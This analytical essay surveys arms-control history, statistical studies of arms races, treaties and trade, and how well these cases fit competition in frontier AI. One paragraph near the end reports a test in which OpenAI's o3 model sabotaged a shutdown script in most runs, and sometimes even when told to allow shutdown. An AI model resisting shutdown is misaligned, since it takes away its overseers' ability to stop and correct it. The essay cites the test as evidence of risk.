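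Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, the public's main complaint, but *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) finds that it did little to slow the growth of arsenals.

The first limits on the arsenals themselves came in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The limit was later reduced to one site each. Missile defences posed a security dilemma because protecting one country's cities would weaken its rival's ability to retaliate, and the rival would probably respond by building more missiles. A second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

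Neither agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads, each with its own target, in 1970. It eventually had 31 submarines with 16 of these missiles each, or 496 launchers. At about ten warheads per missile, they carried nearly 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The freeze allowed it about 308 of its heaviest missiles, which could carry about 3,080 warheads at ten per missile.

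The competition therefore moved from launchers to warheads, which in one respect made a crisis more dangerous. An attacker might destroy a land-based missile carrying ten warheads with only one or two warheads, so each side had more reason to fire first. American engineers had developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, yet the programme continued after the treaty capped those defences.

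The limit on defences worked better. Neither country built a nationwide defence before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Some of this restraint would have happened without the treaty. Many American scientists doubted that the defences would work, the Senate came within one vote of blocking them in 1969, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. But a treaty could reassure each government that the other would not revive its programme, which a domestic vote could not do. Woolf concludes that the agreements of the 1970s reduced pressure for an arms race even though they did not restrain warhead numbers.

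Vaynman and Volpe help explain why missile limits succeeded in 1972 after similar talks had failed in 1964. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still launched from large open sites. The Americans could then tell them apart by satellite, so they dropped their demand for inspections.

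### Reductions and the end of New START

Treaties from the late 1980s onwards required cuts. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the 1991 START treaty cut long-range weapons. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases.

Woolf notes that these cuts came as relations improved. The two governments decided that they needed fewer weapons, then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without signing a treaty, which is good evidence for this view. The treaties still helped, because inspections and exact limits let each government see that the other was cutting too.

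New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on either country's nuclear forces.

Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. In July, Woolf wrote that there were still no negotiations. That month, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to observe the old limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

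In August, as the six months ran out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to extend the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Both newspapers are Russian and relied on Russian officials or sources, who have an interest in blaming Washington. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman later said talks should have begun "yesterday".

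On November 19, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable in their declaration and no mention of negotiations on a three-way treaty. China has consistently rejected such a treaty because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

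The end of New START could show how much the treaty had been restraining the United States and Russia. Both countries can load stored warheads onto existing missiles faster than they can build new ones, so a quick rise in deployed warheads would suggest that the limit had mattered. But China's growing arsenal and the war in Ukraine could also explain the rise, and without inspections, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the numbers had risen.

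### Biological and chemical weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The treaty mostly confirmed a decision the United States had already made. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already gave the country a powerful deterrent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. It created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

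In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was complying with the ban. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. This suspicion, which the ban failed to remove, was one of the reasons for the race.

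Inspections would have been hard to add. A factory that grows microbes for vaccines may be able to grow them for weapons, and many industries use the same equipment. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. The military value of these weapons was already falling, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. But inspectors also had large declared stocks they could count, and chemical companies accepted visits after negotiating limits to protect trade secrets.

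Cheating continued on a smaller scale. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and then used chemical weapons again. The treaty has eliminated large arsenals but has not prevented every attack.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members do not divert nuclear material to bombs.

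The bargain succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it required much less of the two superpowers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then neither had a monopoly to give up, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

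Other governments still had to accept inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors sent by Moscow would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce the danger of an attack. Vaynman and Volpe think countries could accept inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial work, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks.

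The treaty has several gaps:

- It allows members to enrich uranium and produce plutonium under inspection, which can bring them close to a bomb.
- A member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.
- Inspectors originally concentrated on material that governments had declared, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after the Gulf War of 1991.

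Iraq's cheating led to a stronger inspection system in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that agree to it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines three types of nuclear agreement and finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used system for each type, though weaker earlier systems had significant ones. This is encouraging, but the record would not include failures that nobody has discovered, and countries that intend to cheat are less likely to accept the strongest inspections.

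President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany, and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty did much less to restrain the superpowers, and the Soviet stockpile continued to grow until the mid-1980s.

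### Which agreements succeed

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) survey attempts to control weapons, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if a few states cheated or the restraint did not last.

Scharre and Lamberth find that the success of an agreement depends first on whether states want a limit. A weapon's military value matters most, and states weigh it against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising the weapon seems. Most of the successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, though Scharre and Lamberth reject the idea that states never give up useful ones. They argue that in wartime, armies hold back from using a weapon mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

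A limit that states want must also be practical. It needs a clear line and enough information to reveal cheating, and it works better if only a few countries have to agree. States must also be able to obey it in combat. Early twentieth-century rules told submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them, but surfacing to do so made the submarines easy targets. States followed such rules at first, then abandoned them.

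The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently meets most of these conditions. Scharre and Lamberth say it has worked remarkably well, although it has no inspectors. Armies also give up little by complying, because they have many other ways to disable soldiers and may still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. We can't tell from Scharre and Lamberth's measure of success whether armies would have used many blinding lasers without the ban.

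Vaynman and Volpe concentrate on the technology itself. They classified 24 military technologies by how easily observers can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships and tanks: deals with limited inspections or none |
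| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites: almost no deals |

Agreements are hardest to reach in the last group, the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall. Of the five technologies already in that group, only biotechnology produced an arms-control agreement, and its treaty has no inspections.

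Five is a small number, and Vaynman and Volpe made the classifications themselves. Their best evidence comes from 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over two technologies. The two governments signed another agreement on missiles that June but made little progress on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Hostility between the governments cannot explain the different outcomes, but the different military value of the two technologies might.

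Countries had less to lose from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Companies could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, had supported international limits since 1986. The treaty's trade restrictions put pressure on countries to join, and poorer countries received more time to switch and, from 1990, money to help them do so.

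Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it originally covered fell by almost 99 per cent. Scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in one banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. But the treaty also created a new problem, because some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases. Countries agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

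The protocol changed companies' behaviour much more than most arms agreements changed governments' behaviour. Substitutes were probably the main reason, because a country could give up the chemicals without giving up refrigerators. A state that gives up an effective weapon may have no other way to get the security it provided.

| Technology | Type of agreement | Verification | Effect on competition |
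|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | International ownership, proposed but never adopted | UN control and inspections | None; both programmes continued |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Ban on tests above ground and under water | Detection from abroad | Moved testing underground |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Cap on sites and interceptors | Satellites | Restrained defences that both sides already doubted |
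| Long-range missiles, 1972 | Freeze on launchers | Satellites | Capped launchers and moved competition to warheads |
| Long-range warheads, 1991 to 2026 | Reductions and caps | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Large cuts, mostly following better relations |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Complete ban | None | The US had already stopped; the Soviet programme grew |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Complete ban | Declarations and inspections | Eliminated declared stocks; some attacks continued |
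| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Ban for most members | Inspections of civilian plants | Probably limited the spread; superpower arsenals kept growing |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban on one use | None | Little known use, but demand may have been low |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | Phase-out with trade penalties | Reporting and measurements of the air | Nearly ended production; some substitutes caused other harm |

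## Statistical studies of arms races, treaties and trade

Histories of individual arms races cannot show how often a race ends in war, because historians mostly write about the famous ones. Political scientists have tried to find out by listing every dispute or pair of countries over a long period and comparing those that had an arms race, a treaty or heavy trade with those that did not.

### Arms races and war

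The modern debate began with Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

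Multiplying the rates can give a largely one-sided buildup the same score as a mutual one. The product is 100 if both countries' spending grows by 10 per cent a year, but also if one country's grows by 50 per cent and the other's by 2 per cent.

Wallace also split the world wars, which provided most of his evidence, into separate disputes between pairs of countries. A war between three allies and two opponents contains six such pairs, so one war can look like six confirmations of the theory.

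Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and the list of disputes, and ran the test again on major-power disputes between 1816 and 1970. He counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years. The link almost vanished. In 1997, Susan Sample tried several combinations of definitions and lists of disputes, and found a positive link whichever she used, even after leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars. The table includes one of her tests, which used Diehl's definition on a longer list of disputes:

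| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's result is weak evidence that arms races are harmless. War was about twice as common after an arms race, and with only 13 races, one more war would have raised the share of races followed by war from 23 to 31 per cent. The gap in Sample's data is larger and would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000 if arms races and war were unrelated. But most arms races in her data did not lead to war, and more than half of the wars began without one.

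All three studies start from disputes that had already broken out, so their data would leave out any arms race that made both sides cautious enough to avoid disputes altogether. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) looked instead for arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and war more likely, which is the best evidence here against the idea that racing keeps the peace. However, only 13 of the 79 wars they considered followed an arms race, so preventing races would not have prevented most wars.

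### Whether rivalry causes both

An association this strong could appear even if arms races did nothing. Suppose hostile pairs of countries go to war in 25 per cent of their disputes and less hostile pairs in 5 per cent, whether or not they have been racing. Suppose also that hostile pairs race more often:

| | Hostile pairs | Less hostile pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 80 disputes, 20 wars | 20 disputes, 1 war | 100 disputes, 21 wars |
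| Without an arms race | 20 disputes, 5 wars | 80 disputes, 4 wars | 100 disputes, 9 wars |

From the totals alone, arms races appear to more than double the risk of war. The gap is only a little smaller than the one Sample found in 1997.

Crescenzi and Diehl raised this problem in their reply to her, *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), and asked for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and his co-authors tried to separate the causes of disputes from the causes of war, and still found that arms races were associated with both. In 2011, Rider, Findley and Diehl found that arms races were most dangerous in rivalries that had already produced many disputes. This could mean that arms races do the most harm when relations are already bad, or that they are a symptom of bad relations. In 2012, Sample found that build-ups raised the chance of escalation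 among rivals and non-rivals alike.

Governments may also arm because they expect a war. Sample's *Anticipating War?* (2016) examined this possibility for wars over territory and found that states do make final preparations for war, but only after their relations have worsened over time. She argues that this fits the "steps-to-war" theory, in which a territorial dispute is unlikely to become a war unless policies such as arms build-ups escalate it. The order of events supports her, since a build-up that came years before anyone expected war cannot simply have been preparation for it. But the order of events does not rule out that a government planned a war from the start, as Hitler's did.

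### The period since 1945

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the analysis to smaller countries. Build-ups on both sides made escalation more likely in disputes between two major powers or between two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor power. After the Second World War, the period most like today's, the association was much weaker, and among major powers it disappeared.

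Nuclear weapons could explain the change, because they make a major-power war so destructive that leaders avoid one even during a race. But there have been so few wars between major powers since 1945 that a real effect of arms races on war would be very hard to detect. The pattern's disappearance is therefore mildly reassuring about the United States and China, but it is very weak evidence about the danger of a rare nuclear war.

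*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), the most recent large study, measured military spending rather than arms races. It compared the spending of 161 countries with their involvement in conflicts over 75 years. Each country was compared with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a hostile neighbour. A 12 per cent increase in spending, about the average yearly change, had no clear link to conflict over the next two or three years. After ten years or more, the risk of conflict was about 2 per cent lower, which would reduce the average chance of being in a conflict from 26 per cent to about 25.4 per cent.

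Almost all of the fall was in conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups, which limits the result's value to advocates of peace through strength. Benmelech and Monteiro found no clear effect on conflicts between states. Among pairs of countries that had fought each other at some point, they again found no significant effect on direct conflict. When they also counted indirect conflict, such as backing the other country's enemies, an 11 per cent increase in the pair's combined spending went with a fall of about 5 per cent in the chance of conflict ten years later.

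Combined spending is a poor measure of an arms race. If one country spends $900 billion and another spends $10 billion, doubling the second country's budget would raise the total by only about 1 per cent. Studying only pairs of countries that had fought also leaves out any pair that deterrence kept at peace throughout.

Benmelech and Monteiro say their long-run country estimates should not be read as causal. They expect these estimates to overstate the danger of military spending, because governments tend to spend more when they fear a war. That is plausible, and it makes the lack of a short-run increase more convincing. But their short-run estimate was positive when they used only data up to the mid-1990s, and it declined gradually from the 1970s. An average that includes three quieter decades may be a poor guide to a new rivalry between great powers.

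### Treaties and the selection problem

Comparing countries that sign a treaty with countries that do not raises a similar difficulty. Governments choose whether to sign, and they tend to sign treaties that require what they already meant to do. Political scientists call this the selection problem. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 90 have no interest in a weapon and sign a ban on it. The other 10 want the weapon and refuse to sign, and five of them build it. All the members complied and only non-members built the weapon, but the ban changed no country's behaviour.

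The problem can reverse a conclusion. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade mostly kept to it. In 2005, Jana von Stein accounted for the conditions that led governments to accept the rule and reported that most of its apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year that the effect returned when they used a different correction.

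The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the arms agreement that researchers have tested most thoroughly. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But this record partly reflects who remains a member, because a government can stay out of the treaty or, as North Korea did, leave before it builds a bomb.

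Statistical studies of why countries pursue nuclear weapons have usually looked at their access to the technology and the threats they face, with treaty membership as an additional factor. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises 13 such studies, which produced mixed results. Even when a simple comparison of treaty members and non-members finds an effect, it can mislead, because a country without dangerous rivals is both more likely to join the treaty and less likely to want a bomb.

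Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept international commitments in general, then adjusted for that willingness when comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a country's general attitude to treaties may be a poor guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. A government could sign dozens of agreements on trade and the environment and refuse only the one that would stop its weapons programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have nuclear weapons, which makes the treaty look effective in any comparison, but they stayed out largely to keep the option of a bomb.

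Other errors would hide a real effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu argue that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing. If inspections in one country reassure its neighbour, the neighbour has less reason to build a bomb, even if it has not joined the treaty. Comparing members with non-members would miss this benefit because both groups receive it. The comparison also has very few non-members to draw on, since nearly every country is now a member.

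In 2022, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties on many subjects and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. In other fields, including security, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. Trade agreements may do well partly because members can easily punish a breach by raising their own tariffs, whereas responding to a secret weapons programme by building more weapons restarts the arms race.

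A treaty can also change the quantities it limits much more than it changes total military effort. To help win Senate approval of New START, the Obama administration promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on modernising the facilities and warheads that the treaty left in place. A study that counted only deployed warheads would not capture this spending, although it would record the reduction in warheads.

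### Trade and conflict

The argument that trading partners have more to lose by fighting has the longest statistical record of the three. John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared thousands of pairs of countries year by year. For each pair, they measured trade between the two as a share of each country's economy and used the smaller share, because the country that needs the trade less is freer to start a fight. In 2001, they estimated that raising this share by a typical amount (one standard deviation) lowered the yearly risk of a militarised dispute by 43 per cent. Such disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. A yearly risk of 3 per cent, for example, would fall to about 1.7 per cent.

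Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996 with data from 1870 to 1938. Low or moderate economic dependence seemed to reduce disputes, but extensive dependence made them more likely. Trade had no influence on whether countries went to war.

Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured dependence. Barbieri used trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, not of its economy. The two are related as follows:

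*trade with partner ÷ size of economy = (trade with partner ÷ total trade) × (total trade ÷ size of economy)*

Suppose two countries each do half their trade with a single partner, but total trade is worth 4 per cent of one country's economy and 60 per cent of the other's. Barbieri's measure gives both a score of 50 per cent, although without that partner the first country would lose trade worth 2 per cent of its economy and the second 30 per cent. Erik Gartzke and Quan Li showed in 2003 that this difference in measurement could explain much of the disagreement between the findings. Oneal and Russett's measure is better for estimating what a country would lose by fighting.

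Their estimate could also reflect countries trading less because they expect to fight. In 2004, Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny jointly estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other and found that conflict reduced trade, but trade did not reduce conflict. In 2010, Hegre, Oneal and Russett controlled better for countries' size and the distance between them, and found that trade did reduce conflict. Neighbours trade more and have more to fight about, so an analysis that controls poorly for distance can easily hide a peaceful effect of trade. The later result seems more convincing, but the estimated effect depends too much on the controls to support a precise forecast.

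*Make Trade Not War?* (Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, 2008) explains why globalisation might not bring peace. Trade between two countries increases what they would lose in a war with each other, but trade with everyone else reduces it, because each can turn to other partners. If a country buys goods worth 6 per cent of its economy from a rival and has no other supplier, a war puts all of that at risk. If other suppliers could replace two-thirds of the goods, only 2 per cent is at risk. A government with less to lose is less willing to make concessions in a crisis.

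In data from 1950 to 2000, Martin and his co-authors found that countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, while countries that were more open to the rest of the world were more likely to. To deal with reverse causation, they used outside influences on trade that they assumed had no direct effect on war. Nobody can fully test that assumption, but the finding fits their theory closely and would be hard to explain by hostility alone.

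This result makes Diane Coyle's observation that world trade has barely shrunk less reassuring if the United States and China are replacing each other with different suppliers. Total trade can hold steady even as the economic damage each would suffer from a war between them falls. Diversification still has benefits, because a small country that adds suppliers to avoid depending on either power becomes harder to coerce.

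Trade may affect arms spending as well as war. Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko (2015), in *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending*, built a model of all three and fitted it to data. In the model, when trade between two hostile countries becomes cheaper, they are less likely to fight, so both cut their defence budgets. Other countries then feel safer and cut theirs. The estimated worldwide benefit of these cuts is about the same size as the direct gains from the extra trade.

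That is the most direct link in this literature between economic separation and an arms build-up. But the chain of cuts follows from assumptions about how governments set their budgets. Trade also makes countries richer, and Benmelech and Monteiro found that national income and income per person accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in military spending. A government that expects a rival to turn its gains from trade into weapons could reasonably prefer to trade less.

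### Applying the averages to AI

Even for ordinary weapons, the data are poor. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Arms*, warn that missing values and measurement error in military spending data threaten the validity of existing findings, and they offer a new dataset that estimates the missing values. Even perfect budget data could miss an arms race in AI. Suppose AI is 1 per cent of a defence budget, as Paul Scharre estimated for the United States, and AI spending doubles every year for three years while other spending stays the same. The total budget grows by only 7 per cent, or a little over 2 per cent a year, which would not count as an arms race under Diehl's 8 per cent rule.

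Tracking the weapons themselves avoids part of this problem. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) records when countries adopted 31 technologies, from small arms to combat helicopters and ballistic missiles. Anyone compiling a similar record for AI would have to decide when a country "has" a capability that may arrive in a software update, and identify which company's model its armed forces use. Most investment in frontier AI is private and would not appear in either kind of data.

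The findings on trade should apply to AI better than those on arms races or treaties, because a factory shutdown caused by a lack of imported parts harms a country's economy about as much whatever weapons the country owns. The arms-race findings apply only if competition in AI becomes a military build-up between hostile states. In that case, they suggest that war would be more likely but still not the usual outcome. They cannot be used to estimate the chance that developers lose control of an AI system, because they cover only disputes and wars between states.

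The studies of arms races also do not compare races under a common rule with races without one. A researcher could make that comparison by recording which weapons a treaty limited and whether rivals then armed more slowly. However, the selection problem would arise again, because rivals that agree to a limit may already have wanted to slow down.

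## How well the historical cases fit AI

There are no past AI races to learn from, so people who advise governments usually reason from a single older technology, most often the atomic bomb. The comparison helps only if AI shares the features that decided the outcome of the older case.

### How an analogy misleads

While President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, he wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich." He meant the 1938 meeting at which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson ignored the warnings.

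In *Analogies at War*, Khong draws on interviews with senior officials to argue that analogies shaped Johnson's decisions on Vietnam and were not only used to justify them. Officials concluded from Munich that giving way would lead to a bigger war, and from Korea, where American troops had driven back an invasion in 1950, that intervention could work. They also learned from Korea that China might join the war if they pushed too far north, which helps explain why they escalated gradually.

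George Ball, a senior State Department official, listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam in an October 1964 memo. South Korea had a stable government and United Nations backing, and it faced an enemy army crossing its border. South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency that the North supplied by slow infiltration. Ball did not persuade his colleagues. Khong's explanation is that people choose the case that comes to mind most easily, then interpret new facts to fit it.

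Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, lists reasons why some cases come to mind more easily than others. Politicians favour events they lived through, well-known events and the most recent war. The day after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush complained that his advisers were all thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. He used Vietnam instead.

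The lesson of Munich also assumes that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check. Lessons from arms control often depend on similar guesses, such as what Japan would have built without the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

### AI beside battleships, bombers and the bomb

Asking the same questions about every case makes the differences harder to ignore. These six all affected whether earlier limits were possible:

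| Question | Battleships, 1922 | Bombers, 1932 | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals count it? | Yes, in shipyards | Partly; airliners could become bombers | Launchers yes, stored warheads with difficulty | Large data centres partly, models no |
| Is civil use separable from military? | Mostly | Poorly | Partly; power plants and bombs share some technology | Barely |
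| Who owns it? | Navies | Air forces, and airlines for convertible aircraft | Governments | Mostly companies |
| How many can build it? | A few naval powers | Many industrial countries | Nine countries have them | About a dozen companies at most, though many more can copy or adapt models |
| How fast does it change? | Over several years | Within a few years | Slowly; missiles serve for decades | Within months |
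| Does it endanger its builder? | Only through its cost | Very little | Through accidents and retaliation | Possibly, if developers lose control |

On this list, AI has more in common with the bombers of 1932 than with the atomic bomb. Disarmament negotiators could not separate bombers from airliners, even though converting an airliner required bomb racks and a trained crew. The problem is worse with AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, with no change for an inspector to find.

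Even weapons that inspectors can count become harder to limit once software determines what they can do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones in Ukraine fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range. These failures give both sides a reason to replace the radio link with onboard software, and by late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could pursue a target on their own once they had locked onto it. An inspector could count the drones in a warehouse without learning which ones could do this.

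Hardware is the most promising thing to count. Training a frontier model takes specialised chips in large data centres, so several writers want to control chips as inspectors control uranium. Hatz reports that this comparison is limited because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and because others can copy a trained model once someone releases it. Counting chips can therefore help to limit who builds new frontier models, but it does much less to limit who uses models that have already been released.

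The naval powers owned the ships they agreed to scrap, but frontier AI is privately owned, so a treaty on AI would work only if each government could make its own companies comply. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes frontier AI companies as able to alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. There may also be little time to negotiate a treaty. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) found that experts in Silicon Valley expected an extraordinary takeoff within a couple of years.

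AI could be easier to limit than older weapons, mainly because it could endanger its own builder. No navy had to worry that its own battleships would resist orders. In a May 2025 test by Palisade Research, which Dodge and Hochberg describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The test was contrived, and editing a script is far less serious than causing a catastrophe. But a government that took this danger seriously would have a reason to accept a limit even if it expected to win the race.

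### Two attempts to rate the comparison

Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds it less favourable for coordination on most of them. The ratings are his own judgement. These are the ones for nuclear weapons and AI:

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, with a civil power sector | Both |
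| Separating civil from military use | Limited | Impossible |
| Verification | Observable materials | Difficult, though large-scale computing is partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | Mixed | Low; leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
| Time available | Decades passed before a comprehensive treaty | Possibly less |

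Dasdan is right that AI is harder to verify and to separate from civil industry than nuclear weapons are. But the first three rows all depend heavily on AI being useful to both armies and businesses, so counting unfavourable rows exaggerates the difference.

Some of the other ratings are too pessimistic. A limit on only the most capable models would leave countries with the others, which are adequate for most civil uses, though not for a military lead. Restraint also may not hurt a leader's reputation at home. Niall Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans said AI needs regulation. Governments have sometimes acted much faster than they did on nuclear weapons. The Washington naval conference, which Dasdan does not include, produced a treaty in under three months.

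Dasdan also treats biological weapons as a case of substantial but imperfect coordination, although the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after signing the ban. Given that record, AI's position looks less exceptional. The eight dimensions do not include the danger to the builder, even though elsewhere in the paper he makes it the main reason every competitor might prefer restraint.

Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history is more favourable to the comparison. She argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating failed plans and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, draws a warning from the Soviet spies who penetrated the American bomb project despite its tight security. He rejects plans to postpone AI safety research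 until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because rivals would probably be too close behind to leave time for it.

The review included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so its conclusion that the analogy is useful is unsurprising. A past case must also resemble the present one more closely than Hatz suggests to serve as a warning. For example, the Soviet Union's rejection of the 1946 Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy is a warning about China only if China would react similarly to an unequal offer.

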